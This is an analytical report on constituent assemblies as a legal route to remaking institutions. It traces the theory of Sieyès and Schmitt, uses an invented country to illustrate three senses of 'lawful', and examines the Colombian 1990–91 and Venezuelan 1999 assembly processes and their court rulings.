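# Constituent assemblies as a fast legal route to remaking institutions

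## Constituent power and the claim that it outranks existing institutions

A constituent assembly is a body elected to write a new constitution. Many such assemblies have met after a revolution, a war or independence, when the old government had already gone. The Venezuelan assembly of 1999 met while an elected congress and a supreme court were still at work, and it claimed authority over both. That claim depends on the idea of constituent power, which is the power to make a constitution and is usually attributed to the people as a whole. The institutions that a constitution creates, such as a congress, a president and courts, are constituted powers, and the constitution binds them. Supporters reason that if the people made the constitution, they stand above it, and so does an assembly that acts for them.

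### What an assembly above the constitution escapes

A president who wants a third term or a friendlier supreme court can often find a bare majority in the legislature, but constitutions require more than that for such changes, chiefly through their amendment rules. In the United States, two-thirds of both houses of Congress must propose an amendment, or two-thirds of the state legislatures must ask for a convention, and three-quarters of the states must then ratify the result. *¿Hacia un nuevo concepto de poder constituyente?* (Hernández Camargo, 2001) describes the two procedures in Venezuela's 1961 constitution. Lesser changes needed the approval of the state legislatures, while fundamental ones had to be adopted by congress and then approved by a majority of the voters in a referendum.

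Courts enforce these rules by striking down laws that conflict with the constitution. Some courts also annul amendments, and some constitutions contain "eternity clauses", which no amendment may repeal. Michael Coenen lists both devices in a 2015 review for the online law journal Jotwell. Fixed terms prevent anyone from dismissing judges for unwelcome rulings before their terms end, and require presidents to face the voters on a date they did not choose.

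The safeguards depend on one another. *Constitutional Theory* (Schmitt 1928) records that when the German parliament wanted to extend the president's term in October 1922, it had to do so by constitutional amendment, which required a two-thirds majority. But the amendment threshold, the court's jurisdiction and the judge's term all exist only because the constitution creates them, so an assembly that stands above the constitution does not have to defeat them one at a time. The amendment rule does not apply to it, the court has no jurisdiction over it, and it can end a term of office whenever it chooses. A leader with 55 percent of the seats in a congress cannot pass an amendment alone if amendments need two-thirds, but can do almost anything with the same share of such an assembly.

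### Sieyès, 1789

The distinction between constituent and constituted powers comes from Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès, a French priest whose pamphlet *What Is the Third Estate?* circulated from January 1789. The French king had just agreed to summon the Estates-General, an assembly of three orders of society, the clergy, the nobility and the Third Estate, which meant everybody else. Sieyès calculated that if each order had equal weight, some 200,000 privileged people would control two-thirds of the will of a nation of 26 million. He argued that the Estates-General could not change this arrangement, because its own composition was in dispute and a body cannot judge its own constitution. This report uses the translation in *Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès* (2014), edited by Oliver Lembcke and Florian Weber.

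He resolved this by asking where governments get their power. In his account, isolated individuals first unite into a nation. The nation then forms a common will, and when it grows too large to meet, it has delegates exercise part of that will. Delegates cannot rewrite the terms of their own delegation, so the constitution binds the legislature and the executive but not the nation, which he called "prior to everything" and subject only to natural law. He argued that a promise by the nation to act only through certain procedures would be a contract with itself, and a party on both sides of a contract can release itself at will. He also argued that if such a promise were binding, a tyrant who briefly captured the procedures could use them to silence the nation permanently.

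Since a large nation cannot assemble, it elects "extraordinary representatives". Sieyès wanted them elected in stages, starting in France's 40,000 parishes and moving up through districts and provinces. These deputies take the nation's place, and no constitutional form restricts how they meet or decide.

Sieyès also set limits on the extraordinary deputies. They need only special powers, and the nation appoints them "for just one purpose, and only for a limited time", so he thought few precautions against abuse were necessary. The same people could sit in both the extraordinary body and the ordinary legislature, but the two functions had to stay separate. Later users of the theory have tended to keep the freedom from constitutional forms but drop the restriction to a single purpose. Sieyès himself moved towards more safeguards, and by 1795 he was proposing a constitutional jury to hear complaints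 that the authorities had broken the constitution.

### Schmitt, 1928

Carl Schmitt, a conservative German jurist, turned the revolutionary argument into a general theory of constitutions. His standing remains in dispute, mainly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* notes, because he supported National Socialism and took an active part in it. His *Constitutional Theory*, published five years before the Nazis took power, is about the German constitution of 1919, which the National Assembly had drawn up in Weimar.

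Schmitt defines constituent power as a political will able to decide what kind of state a people will live in, such as a monarchy or a republic. He treats that decision as the constitution itself, and calls the numbered articles "constitutional laws", which carry out the decision and depend on it. In his view, constituent power remains alongside and above the constitution it produced, and no procedure laid down in advance can bind it.

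From February 1919, when it convened, until the new constitution took effect that August, the Weimar National Assembly had no legal limits except those it set for itself. It could pass urgent laws as well as draft the constitution, and it could change its own provisional constitution by simple majority. Schmitt called an assembly in this position a "sovereign dictator", but added that it was not the sovereign, because it held a commission from the people, who could withdraw it.

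The German monarchy collapsed in November 1918, and its constitution collapsed with it. Schmitt describes an assembly that convenes after a revolution has removed the old constitutional laws. Further argument is needed to apply his description to later cases where the old constitution is still in force and a congress elected under it is still sitting.

### Original and derived power, amendment and replacement

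Constitutional lawyers distinguish original from derived constituent power. Original power is said to be unbound by existing law. Derived power changes the constitution under the constitution's own rules, as when a congress passes an amendment by a two-thirds majority and the voters approve it.

Schmitt and the Venezuelan jurist Brewer-Carías disagree about the nature of derived power, the authority to amend a constitution. Schmitt regarded it as one more constituted power, limited like the rest. Brewer-Carías, in *El desequilibrio entre soberanía popular y supremacía constitucional y la salida constituyente*, an article on the legal dispute of 1999, calls it "instituted" constituent power and treats it as a separate category. He points out that under the 1961 constitution, a general reform went through the people's representatives and then to the people in a referendum. Insisting on that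 procedure did not exclude the people, because it was how they had agreed to act.

Amendment changes parts of a constitution that stays in force, while replacement puts a new constitution in its place. The distinction is not always clear. Schmitt based it on substance, arguing that no majority, however large, could lawfully use the German amendment article to turn the republic into a hereditary monarchy, because that would destroy the decision on which the article depended. Replacement does not always need original power either, since the Swiss constitution of 1874 allowed the whole document to be revised at any time with the consent of a majority of the voters and a majority of the cantons.

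### The argument and its weak points

The case for an assembly that outranks congress and courts has four premises.

1. The people's power to make a constitution comes before any constitution.
2. A vote can express that power.
3. An assembly elected for the purpose inherits it.
4. The assembly may therefore override the institutions that already exist.

Hugo Chávez, Venezuela's president in 1999, declared that neither the president, congress nor the supreme court could put itself above an elected sovereign assembly, according to Brookings' *Hugo Chavez's Constitutional Legacy*. A person can accept some of the premises behind this claim and still reject it.

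Some legal theorists reject the claim that the people's constituent power comes first, because they consider constituent power redundant. Loughlin's *On constituent power* attributes this view to a family of legal thought that includes liberals such as Lon Fuller and Ronald Dworkin, for whom the legal order and its values matter and need no founding will behind them. Loughlin himself takes a third position, that constituent power is a relationship, the part of constitutional order that stays open and provisional, and not the will of any subject. If he is right, it is hard to see how anybody could hand it over to an assembly.

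A more practical difficulty is that somebody has to count as the people before the people can act, and a law normally settles who is on the electoral roll. Schmitt admitted that his theory presupposes a people already conscious of itself as a political unit, and that in France the absolute monarchy had created the unity the revolutionaries relied on. One of his own examples shows that a constitution's preamble can be written in the name of a people even when many inhabitants had no say in it. Only delegates of Czech and Slovak parties sat in the assembly that adopted Czechoslovakia's constitution of 1920. By his figures, almost 5 million of the country's 13.6 million inhabitants had no representation there, and no referendum followed.

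Voters in a referendum can express constituent power only by answering a question that someone else has written. Schmitt had faith in the popular will but conceded that its expressions are "easily mistaken, misinterpreted, or falsified", because a people without organization can do little more than say yes or no. He noted that the plebiscites Napoleon and his nephew Louis Napoleon held between 1799 and 1852 all produced overwhelming majorities for yes. He attributed this partly to government pressure and partly to the fact that a no meant insecurity and disorder, while a yes merely accepted what had already happened. In 1799, for example, the government treated the new constitution as valid before the vote on it.

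The legal status of the vote is a separate problem. Schmitt argued that citizens voting in a referendum provided for by the constitution or a statute act as a constituted power, with only the authority the rules give them. Brewer-Carías reached a similar conclusion about Venezuela. The convening referendum, the vote on whether to call an assembly, was a consultation under an electoral statute, and in his view nobody had the power to turn it into a way of changing the constitution. Supporters reply that a sovereign people does not lose its sovereignty by voting under a statute. That may be so, but then something other than the statute has to show that the voters acted as the sovereign, and the usual evidence is the result of the vote itself.

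Sieyès and Schmitt disagreed about whether a constituent assembly inherits the people's constituent power. For Sieyès, the common will of the extraordinary deputies has the same value as the will of the nation. Schmitt thought this undemocratic. He wrote that the people's constitution-making will cannot be represented without turning democracy into aristocracy, and that it would have been more consistent to let the people decide on the text. Much of constitutional practice is closer to Schmitt's view on this point. In September 1792 the French National Convention decreed that only a constitution accepted by the people could be valid. A ratifying referendum lets the people refuse an assembly's finished text, which makes little sense if the assembly already holds the people's whole power.

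An assembly's makeup also depends on the rules for electing it, and somebody has to write those too. Under winner-take-all districts, a movement with a little over half of the vote can take nearly all of the seats. The theory of constituent power doesn't settle whether such an assembly represents the people as a whole or only the majority.

Even if the argument holds up to this point, it does not follow that delegates chosen to draft a constitution should also govern or override existing institutions. Voters choose them for a task that ends, and the text they produce takes effect when it is finished. Cecilia Sosa Gómez, the chief justice of Venezuela's supreme court in 1999, made this objection. According to Brookings, she argued that the assembly's job was to write a constitution, not to destroy institutions. Sieyès's description of such delegates as serving a single purpose for a limited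 time supports her.

The defenders' best reply, which also comes from Sieyès, is that existing institutions have an interest in the outcome. A congress that stands to lose its powers can withhold an assembly's funding, and a court can delay its work through litigation, so a body meant to redesign these institutions cannot work if it depends on them. This is a good argument for protecting the assembly from obstruction, but a much weaker one for letting it dismiss the congress, since an assembly can be safe from interference without running the country. Drafters who do govern also acquire an interest of their own, because they are writing the rules under which they will later seek office, or deciding whether they need to seek it at all. An early example is the French Convention, which drafted a constitution in 1793 and suspended it after the primary assemblies of voters had accepted it almost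 unanimously. The Jacobin dictatorship then ruled by emergency measures.

### Three senses of "lawful"

People who disagree about whether an assembly acted lawfully often mean different things by "lawful". A step can be lawful because the rules in force at the time permit it, or because a court has ruled that they do, even if it misread them. A step can also become lawful afterwards because officials, parties and citizens come to accept what it produced.

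An invented country, Tavoria, shows how far the three can diverge. Amending its constitution requires the votes of 67 of the 100 members of congress, followed by a referendum, and the constitution does not provide for a constituent assembly. The president's party holds 45 seats. A statute lets her consult the voters on matters of national importance, so she decides to ask them whether they want an assembly to remake the state. The supreme court allows the consultation, remarking in its judgment that sovereignty belongs to the people. Forty-five percent of the electorate turns out and 70 percent of them vote yes, so a little under a third of the electorate has approved the assembly. The president then issues a decree setting the rules for electing it, and her allies win most of the seats. In its second week the assembly dissolves congress and replaces the judges. Four months later a new constitution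 passes in a referendum, and the following year the opposition runs for office under it.

The consultation was lawful under the rules in force, but only as a consultation. Those rules did not provide for electing an assembly, so the election was unlawful under them. Strictly speaking, the court had not approved the election either. It had approved only the consultation question, though the president's lawyers will argue that this covered whatever the answer required. (The Venezuelan supreme court left a similar gap in January 1999.) On the day congress was dissolved, no rule or court ruling authorized the dissolution. If the new judges later declare it valid, it becomes lawful in the judicial sense, but the assembly will have appointed the judges who made that decision. It therefore matters which judges gave a court's approval, when they gave it, and exactly which step they approved.

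Judicial approval is also logically odd, because a court is itself a constituted power. If the people's original power outranks the constitution, the assembly does not need the court's permission. If that power does not outrank the constitution, the court has no authority to waive the amendment rules. Leaders seek the ruling anyway, presumably because soldiers, civil servants and banks are more willing to obey an order backed by a court judgment.

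Tavoria's new constitution is legitimate in the sense that it has been accepted. Schmitt thought that this was the only sense that counted, and that it was meaningless to test a new constitution against the rules of the one it replaced. If each constitution had to be legal under its predecessor, he noted, quoting the Swiss jurist Walther Burckhardt, one illegal founding would invalidate every constitution that followed. Germany's highest court had reasoned in much the same way about the revolutionary government of 1918, holding that a new state authority could be recognized even if its founding was illegal. But Schmitt required very little for acceptance. Silence could count as consent, and so could merely taking part in elections under the new constitution. By that standard, Tavoria's opposition consented to the whole process when it ran to win back its seats. Acceptance also comes too late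 to guide anyone during the process. When the assembly, in its second week, orders a police officer to lock the doors of congress, the officer can rely only on the rules in force and whatever the court has said so far.

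## Colombia 1990–1991: a court allows an assembly the constitution did not provide for

Colombia's constitution of 1886 allowed only Congress to amend it. Under article 218, Congress had to pass an amendment in two successive ordinary sessions, the second time by an absolute majority of each chamber. Voters confirmed Congress's exclusive power in December 1957, when they approved a package of reforms in a plebiscite called by a military junta that was preparing to hand back power. The constitution did not provide for plebiscites. One clause in the package reserved all future amendments to Congress, which ruled out amending the constitution by another popular vote.

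In 1977 President Alfonso López Michelsen tried to have a body other than Congress amend the constitution. That December Congress passed an amendment calling for this body, which became known as the "little constituent assembly". It was to spend a year on a short list of subjects, including departmental government, the courts and constitutional review. The Supreme Court annulled the amendment in May 1978, reasoning that Congress's power to amend came from the constitution and that Congress could not hand it to another body. The next government went back to the ordinary procedure and got a large reform through Congress in 1979. Five citizens sued, and the Corte Suprema de Justicia's *Inexequibilidad de la reforma constitucional de 1979* (1981) struck down that reform too, because of defects in the way Congress had passed it.

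Landau (2018), in *The Trouble with Constituent Power in Latin America*, says that the court's doctrine barred Congress even from amending the constitution to allow change by assembly. Landau generally criticizes assemblies that claim original power, but he thinks Colombia probably had no alternative, because the judges would probably have annulled even a replacement constitution that everyone agreed on and that followed the existing rules. Braver (2018), in *Putting "Abusive Constitutionalism" and Populism in Perspective*, counts five failed attempts by Congress to change the constitution radically. Scholars still dispute how far such failures justify departing from the existing rules.

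President Virgilio Barco ran into both obstacles. Early in 1988 he agreed with the Conservative leader Misael Pastrana to hold a plebiscite on reform, but the Council of State, the highest administrative court, stopped it. He then sent a reform to Congress. His government abandoned it in December 1989, after members of the lower house added a referendum on extradition, the measure the drug cartels feared most.

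### From an extra ballot to an official count

In August 1989 gunmen murdered Luis Carlos Galán, the favourite to win the next presidential election. Students who marched in protest began to campaign for a referendum, and when a first proposal to hold one in January 1990 failed, they found a way to vote without anyone's permission. In congressional elections, Colombians still voted by putting slips printed by the parties into an envelope, one for each contest, instead of marking an official ballot paper. The elections of 11 March 1990 had six contests, and the students asked voters to add a seventh slip in favour of a constituent assembly.

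This "seventh ballot" is remembered as the work of students, though party politicians also contributed to the idea. In the memoir *Las papeletas y la convocatoria a la Constituyente*, Gonzalez Posso (2025) recalls helping to draft a ballot for an assembly in December 1989 and January 1990, though he admits that his memory is partial. He later signed, on behalf of the Democratic Alliance M-19, the agreement on the assembly. The party came from a guerrilla movement that laid down its arms in the week of the March vote.

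Electoral officials did not count the extra slips; a common estimate is about two million. The slips had no legal force, but they gave Barco a reason to ask the question officially.

The president arranged the vote by emergency decree. Colombia had been under a state of siege since 1984, which let the president issue decrees with the force of law to restore public order. Decree 927, of 3 May 1990, required officials to count votes for and against an assembly at the presidential election on 27 May. The Supreme Court reviewed every such decree automatically, and it upheld this one three days before the vote. The ballot question proposed a "constitutional" assembly to "reform" the constitution. The word "constitutional" mattered because a "constituent" assembly might claim the power to replace the constitution. About five million people voted yes, more than 95 percent of those who answered and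 a little over a third of the registered electorate.

César Gaviria, a Liberal, won the presidency on the same day with just under half of the vote. Before going further, he negotiated with the other parties. *El proceso constituyente y la Constitución colombiana de 1991* (Brewer-Carías, 2011) reproduces the account of these talks that Gaviria gave in Caracas in July 1999, ten days before Venezuelans elected their own assembly. The leaders of the Liberals, the Conservatives, the M-19 and the National Salvation Movement, a conservative breakaway, signed two agreements on the number of delegates, how they would be elected and which subjects they could discuss. The four parties' candidates had together taken more than 96 percent of the presidential vote. Gaviria's model was the National Front, the pact by which Liberals and Conservatives had restored civilian government in 1958.

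Decree 1926 of 24 August, again issued under the state of siege, gave the bargain legal form. Voters would decide on 9 December whether to convene the assembly and, in the same vote, choose its 70 elected members. The decree limited the assembly to a list of topics that included Congress, the courts, the political parties and the state of siege.

### The ruling of 9 October 1990

The decree went to the Supreme Court for automatic review, as Decree 927 had. Under rules made in 1989, when traffickers were killing judges, the court kept its proceedings on emergency decrees secret and did not have to publish how each judge had voted. The government addressed this secrecy in the preamble to *Decreto 2384 de 1990* (1990), with the pending case in mind. Even so, the court is known to have upheld the core of Decree 1926 by fourteen votes to twelve, so one judge changing sides would have produced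 a tie.

An emergency decree was valid only if it helped to restore public order, and an assembly to redesign the state did not obviously do that. The court's majority answered that the violence came partly from institutions that had stopped working, and that voters had asked in May for those institutions to be reformed. It therefore treated the assembly as a means of restoring order. The argument has some merit given what Colombia was going through, but it has no clear limit, because almost any constitutional reform could be defended as a way to make a violent country calmer.

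Article 218 and the clause of 1957 were the harder problem. The majority relied on the "primary constituent", the Colombian name for the holder of original power, which they described as "a moral and political power of last resort", able to set the course of the state even in its darkest hours. On this reasoning, Congress's monopoly bound Congress and the president but not the nation. The argument is Sieyès's, and the history of the clause suited it unusually well, because if the people had imposed the monopoly in 1957 by a vote outside the constitution, they could lift it in the same way. The majority also did not have to overrule the decision of 1978. Congress still could not lend its power to an assembly, but this assembly claimed to draw its power from the nation.

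Opponents argued that Article 218 allowed only one procedure for amending the constitution, and the president had not used it. They also argued that emergency powers existed to defend the constitution, so a decree issued under them could hardly open the way to a new one.

The majority accepted that the people stood above the constitution, and then struck out the list of topics. If the nation's power had no legal limits, a president and four party leaders could not impose any by decree. In the same judgment, the court let the assembly go ahead and removed the main safeguard the parties had negotiated. Voters in December would elect a body free to write a whole new constitution, although the question in May had mentioned only reform and the parties had agreed to a fixed agenda.

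The judges applied the principle only in part. They struck down the agenda but kept the number of seats and the method of election, which came from the same agreement. It is logically odd to let constituted powers decide how the people's delegates are chosen but not what they may discuss. But somebody had to write the electoral rules, and these turned out to matter more than the agenda would have.

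### An assembly that nobody controlled

On 9 December 1990 about 3.7 million of some 14.2 million registered voters took part, a turnout of 26 percent, well below May's. Nearly all of them approved convening the assembly, but most of the electorate did not take part in a vote that was supposed to express the will of the people as primary constituent.

The seats went as follows.

| Group | Elected seats |
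|---|---|
| Liberal Party | 25 |
| Democratic Alliance M-19 | 19 |
| National Salvation Movement | 11 |
| Social Conservative Party | 5 |
| Independent Conservatives | 4 |
| Patriotic Union (left) | 2 |
| Christian Union (evangelical) | 2 |
| Indigenous organizations | 2 |

Guerrilla groups that were making peace received four more places, two of them without a vote. The Liberals, who controlled Congress, were 11 seats short of the 36 needed for a majority of the elected members. They could reach 36 with the M-19, or just barely with National Salvation, but those two together had only 30. Every article of the new constitution therefore needed votes from parties that had run against each other. The M-19 had also been at war with the state a year earlier. The delegates acknowledged these divisions when they met in February 1991 by electing three joint presidents: Horacio Serpa for the Liberals,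 Antonio Navarro Wolff for the M-19 and Álvaro Gómez Hurtado for National Salvation.

The electoral rules contributed a good deal to this division. All 70 members were elected from a single nationwide district by proportional representation. A full quota was roughly 50,000 votes, and a list could win a seat with fewer. The Liberals' local machines, which delivered majorities in congressional elections, therefore mattered less, and small organizations with supporters scattered across the country could win seats. Gaviria had accepted these rules in negotiation with his rivals, and would have had strong reason to choose different ones if he had written them alone.

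### How Congress lost its term

The Congress elected in March 1990 had a mandate until July 1994 and remained in place while the assembly worked. Many delegates expected it to sabotage the new constitution, which cut its members' privileges but needed them to pass the first laws putting it into effect. In June 1991 Gaviria and the leaders of the three largest groups agreed to end Congress's mandate early. This would have been much harder to justify if the assembly had been confined to the original list of topics.

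The transitional articles of the constitution, which the assembly proclaimed on 4 July 1991, sent Congress into recess at once and barred it from using any of its powers, even if the president summoned it. Voters would elect a new Congress on 27 October, and it would meet on 1 December. Until then, the president could legislate on listed matters, but a special commission of 36, elected by the assembly in proportion to the size of its groups, could reject his decrees. The new Congress would serve only until July 1994, when the old one's term would have ended.

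As a condition of the deal, the delegates also barred themselves and the ministers then in office from running in the October election. The delegates therefore could not take the seats they had emptied by closing Congress, which answers part of the worry that drafters who govern will write rules for their own benefit. The assembly ended when the text was finished, and it never sat as a legislature beside a suspended Congress. The commission it left behind could block the president but had no program of its own to carry out. In October, the Liberals again won majorities in both chambers.

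Closing Congress was still unlawful under the 1886 constitution, which gave nobody the power to cut short a Congress. Voters had elected its members in March 1990 for four years. The country went almost five months without a functioning legislature. The episode is distinctive because rival parties agreed to the closure, it took effect only through the finished constitution, and the same text set the date of the next election.

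### What the precedent left out

The constitution came into force on the assembly's authority, without a ratifying referendum, and one of its transitional articles put the text and the assembly's other acts beyond judicial review. When citizens challenged it, the new Constitutional Court, which had taken over constitutional review from the Supreme Court, declined to hear them. In the Corte Constitucional's *C 544 92* (1992), the judges said that they were a constituted body with only the powers the constitution gave them, and that judging the work of the 1991 assembly would be an abuse of power, although they could review what a future assembly did.

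Colombia offered other countries four legal propositions. The people can convene an assembly even if the constitution reserves amendment to Congress. A vote organized under an ordinary or emergency rule can serve as evidence that they want one. The authorities that organize the vote cannot restrict what the assembly does, and the courts in place after it finishes will not undo its work.

Article 376 of the new constitution provides for future assemblies. Congress must first pass a law, by a majority of all the members of each chamber, that fixes the assembly's powers, length and composition. At least a third of the whole electoral roll must then approve it. The vote of May 1990 would have narrowly met that threshold, but turnout in December was too low to do so. President Gustavo Petro's later proposal for another assembly was subject to this rule.

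The judges of October 1990 could not know who would sit in the assembly and made no finding about it, and their reasoning did not require control of the assembly to be divided among political forces. Valencia, a constitutional theorist writing during the process, saw that the content and reach of the new norms would depend on which forces prevailed in the assembly. No force prevailed in Colombia's. Brewer-Carías credits the country's later democratic development to the consensus behind the assembly's convening and composition, and he regards the Colombian case as the inspiration for the proposal that Hugo Chávez put to Venezuelan voters in 1998. A lawyer in Caracas could cite the judgment without also accepting Colombia's party agreements, nationwide lists or ban on delegates running for Congress. The judgment's argument about the sovereign people would apply just as well to an assembly in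 which one movement held nearly every seat.

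## Venezuela, December 1998 to July 1999: how the assembly was called and elected

In 1958 a revolt by soldiers and civilians ended a military government in Venezuela, and for the next forty years two parties dominated the country's politics: the social democratic Acción Democrática (AD) and the Christian democratic COPEI. Members of Congress answered to their party leaders more than to their voters, and the parties spread into trade unions, professional associations and neighbourhood groups. Brewer-Carías reports in *The 1999 Venezuelan Constitution-Making Process as an Instrument for Framing the Development* that the two parties' combined share of the vote fell from 92.8 percent in 1988 to 45.9 percent in 1993, and to 11.3 percent in the presidential election of December 1998.

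Hugo Chávez, a former lieutenant-colonel who had led a failed coup in 1992, won the December 1998 presidential election with about 56 percent of the vote. He had made a constituent assembly the centre of his campaign. *Elecciones y referendos en Venezuela* describes how a new alliance, the Polo Patriótico, formed around his candidacy. But Venezuelans had already elected their Congress on 8 November, according to statistics from the Consejo Nacional Electoral, the country's electoral council. AD and COPEI still won 36 percent of the vote between them, and Chávez's allies did not control the new Congress.

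Much of the legal record of what followed comes from Brewer-Carías, who sued to stop Chávez's referendum, won a seat in the assembly as an independent, and campaigned against the constitution it wrote. He calls the assembly's conduct a coup d'état, but he quotes the court rulings at length, so readers can check his interpretation against them. González Cadenas (2020), in *Un proceso constituyente democrático en Venezuela*, calls the same process democratic.

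### What the constitution of 1961 allowed

The 1961 constitution provided for amendment and general reform but did not mention constituent assemblies. General reform was the procedure for adopting a new constitution, and Brewer-Carías describes its steps in *La configuración judicial del proceso constituyente en Venezuela de 1999*. A third of the members of Congress or a majority of the state legislatures could propose a reform. A joint session of the two chambers then had to admit the proposal by a two-thirds vote of those present. The chambers debated the text much as they would an ordinary bill before it went to the voters.

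The two-thirds vote gave Chávez's opponents a veto. Congress would also have written the text, so the parties he had just beaten would have decided how much power to give up. Many lawyers, Brewer-Carías among them, favoured a compromise in which Congress would first pass a short reform adding a constituent assembly to the constitution, and the country would then elect one. But this reform needed the same two-thirds vote. By Brewer-Carías's account, the leaders of the congressional majority showed no willingness to change the constitution, which left the project to Chávez. He announced that he would call an assembly as soon as he took office, without reforming the constitution first.

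Article 181 of the electoral law, an ordinary statute, allowed consultative referendums on matters of special national importance. The president with his cabinet, two-thirds of Congress, or 10 percent of registered voters could call one. Article 185 excluded certain subjects, such as taxes, amnesties and the reduction of human rights, but not constituent assemblies. A president without the votes to open a reform in Congress could therefore still put a question to the whole country.

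### The rulings of 19 January 1999

A group of young lawyers were the first to ask the Supreme Court what Article 181 allowed, filing their request in October 1998, before Chávez had won. In December, three directors of a human rights foundation filed another request that set out the dispute. The president-elect held that a referendum was enough to convene an assembly, because Article 4 of the constitution placed sovereignty in the people. His critics held that the constitution had to provide for an assembly first. The directors took neither side and asked the court to decide. According to Brewer-Carías, Chávez publicly pressured the judges and made threats while they deliberated.

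The court's Political-Administrative Chamber answered both requests on 19 January, two weeks before the inauguration. The Corte Suprema de Justicia's *Procedente la convocatoria a un referendo* (1999), a press note issued the same day, reports that both votes were unanimous. The judges held that a consultative referendum could cover any matter of special national importance that Article 185 did not exclude, including whether to convene a constituent assembly, so no constitutional reform was needed before such a vote.

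The judges did not decide whether the constitution had to be reformed before the assembly was elected. They wrote that the voters' decision would take effect only when the competent authorities carried it out, using "ordinary procedures" under the law in force. One of the two rulings said the authorities could either design the rules for an assembly or first propose a constitutional reform that created one. Brewer-Carías argues that no law gave any authority the power to design an assembly, so the only option was a constitutional reform, which had to go through Congress. His reading of the passage is sound, but the judges did not state that conclusion, though they could easily have done so.

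The judges' reasoning went much further than their answer. They described original constituent power as "prior and superior" to the legal order, and treated the articles on amendment and reform as binding only the constituted powers. From Article 50, which protected rights the constitution did not list, they derived a citizens' right to take part in a referendum. They also argued that people who delegate a power do not give it up entirely, and can still act directly wherever the constitution has not assigned the matter to their representatives.

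Brewer-Carías uses this last argument against the court. The constitution had expressly and in detail assigned constitutional reform to representatives, with a referendum at the end, so by the judges' own test the people could not act directly on it. The objection is stronger in Venezuela than it would have been in Colombia, whose old constitution gave voters no part in amendment. The Italian constitutional lawyer Alessandro Pace considered the judgment important partly because of underlying problems that the judges did not explicitly address.

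A court had confirmed that the planned referendum was lawful under the rules in force, but only as a way of asking for the voters' opinion. Brewer-Carías blames the newspapers for presenting this as approval of the assembly itself. He quotes three headlines from the Caracas daily *El Nacional*. One accurately stated that the referendum required no constitutional reform. Another, printed the next day, announced that the court had no doubts about the viability of the assembly, which the judges had not said. In any case, the argument over whether to reform the constitution first ended. Humberto La Roche, who had drafted one of the two rulings, insisted that October that original power belonged to the people and that the assembly was only an "extraordinary constituted power". Chávez would have found the ruling much harder to use if La Roche had written that in January.

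### The decree of 2 February and the court's attempts to limit it

Chávez took office on 2 February and that day signed Decree No. 3, which called the referendum. In the preamble he cited the January rulings as establishing that the constituent power could change the constitutional order at any time. He had taken this from the judges' reasoning and presented it as their decision.

The decree contained two questions for voters. The first was whether to convene a national constituent assembly "to transform the State" and create a new legal order for a social and participatory democracy. The second was whether to authorize the president to set the rules for electing it, after hearing from political, social and economic groups. Voters would therefore have approved an assembly without knowing how many members it would have, how they would be elected or how long they would sit.

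Article 181 of the statute allowed consultations, but Chávez had worded the first question as a decision and the second as a grant of authority to himself. The constitution also gave the president no power to write electoral rules for a constituent assembly, so the second question was unlawful under the rules in force.

Opponents needed six weeks to get a ruling to that effect. The chamber's preliminary judge rejected the first lawsuits, reasoning that the decree was only a request to the electoral council and had no outside legal effect. The opponents then sued over the council's resolution of 17 February, which repeated the two questions and set the vote for 25 April. On 10 March Chávez retreated and published proposed rules for voters to approve. On 18 March, in a case brought by the lawyer Gerardo Blyde, the court struck out the second question, holding that voters themselves had to decide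 on the assembly's basic rules.

In the same judgment the court tried to settle what it had left open in January. It interpreted the first question as a request for an opinion, whatever its wording. It held that the assembly would owe its existence to the constitution in force, and so could not alter the fundamental principles of a democratic state under the rule of law. On 23 March it added that this interpretation was binding. Brewer-Carías infers that Congress and the courts had to continue undisturbed until voters adopted a new constitution. That inference is natural, but the judges did not state it explicitly.

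Also on 23 March, the electoral council adopted the president's proposed rules without changing their substance. One clause described the assembly "as an original power that embodies popular sovereignty", and Blyde went back to court. On 13 April the Corte Suprema de Justicia (1999) ordered the council to delete those words because they would mislead voters and future members of the assembly about its limits. The corrected text appeared in the official gazette on 21 April, four days before the vote.

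Unlike the Colombian judges, who had removed limits that the politicians wanted, the judges in Caracas were trying to impose limits on a president who wanted none. Their method was weak because they deleted a claim to unlimited power without adding a prohibition. The corrected clause required the assembly to respect the values of Venezuela's republican history, its treaties, the progressive character of human rights and "democratic guarantees", but did not mention the constitution of 1961, Congress or the courts. Citizens had to read the judgments to learn what the assembly could not do. Still, on the eve of the referendum neither the rules in force nor any court ruling supported an assembly with original power, and the Supreme Court had expressly rejected one.

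### The convening referendum of 25 April

About 4.14 million of the 11.02 million registered voters, roughly 38 percent, voted in the referendum. Brewer-Carías gives the yes vote as 92.4 percent in his account of the rulings and 81.9 percent in his English essay, perhaps because officials counted the two questions separately. The *Report of the Electoral Observation Mission in the Republic of Venezuela* puts the number of yes votes at 3,630,666. That is about 44,000 short of one-third of the electorate, the share that Colombia's 1991 constitution requires for an assembly. Venezuela had no such threshold, and the decree did not set one.

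The April vote was lawful as a consultation, but electing an assembly still lacked a clear legal basis because the constitution did not provide for one and Congress had passed no reform. In March, a chamber of the court had insisted that Article 181 permitted only requests for voters' opinions. On 3 June, the same chamber refused to hear a challenge to one of the rules approved in April, reasoning that the electorate had adopted it "in exercise of the constituent power" and that it had "supreme validity". The ruling treated the result of the consultation as binding and, in effect, gave the election the court's approval as well as the voters'.

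The June reasoning also restricted the assembly. If the approved rules were supreme, the assembly had to obey them, and the version the country voted on no longer contained the words "original power". *Poder constituyente originario y Asamblea Nacional Constituyente* (Brewer-Carías, 1999) collects two further rulings, of 17 June and 21 July, in which the chamber treated the April rules as limits on the assembly. It issued the second four days before the election.

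Acceptance, the remaining sense of "lawful", is hard to deny. Opponents who had fought the decree in court, including Brewer-Carías, stood for election in July, which counts as consent on Schmitt's undemanding standard. But they consented to an assembly under the corrected rules, and the electoral council had confused matters on 19 May by issuing regulations for the July election that described the uncorrected March text as the one voters had approved. Brewer-Carías accuses the council of lying to the country. Whatever the motive, government supporters could point to an official document that still contained the deleted phrase.

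### How the electoral rule turned votes into seats

The assembly had 131 seats. Voters filled 104 of them in 24 regional constituencies, one for each state and one for the federal district, and another 24 in a single national constituency. Indigenous peoples chose the remaining three members in an earlier, separate process. Candidates ran as individuals, and no formula matched a party's seats to its share of the vote.

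On the regional ballot, voters could mark as many names as their state had seats, and the candidates with the most votes won. If 60 of 100 voters in a five-seat state marked the government's five candidates and the other 40 marked five opponents, each government candidate would get 60 votes and each opponent 40, so the government would win all five seats. A proportional rule would give the government three seats and its opponents two.

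This system favours a movement whose supporters all mark the same names. Chávez campaigned in every state and gave his supporters a slate to vote for in each constituency. Venezuelans were not used to a president campaigning. For more than a century the constitution had barred presidents from immediate re-election, and the public regarded any government involvement in an election campaign as illegitimate.

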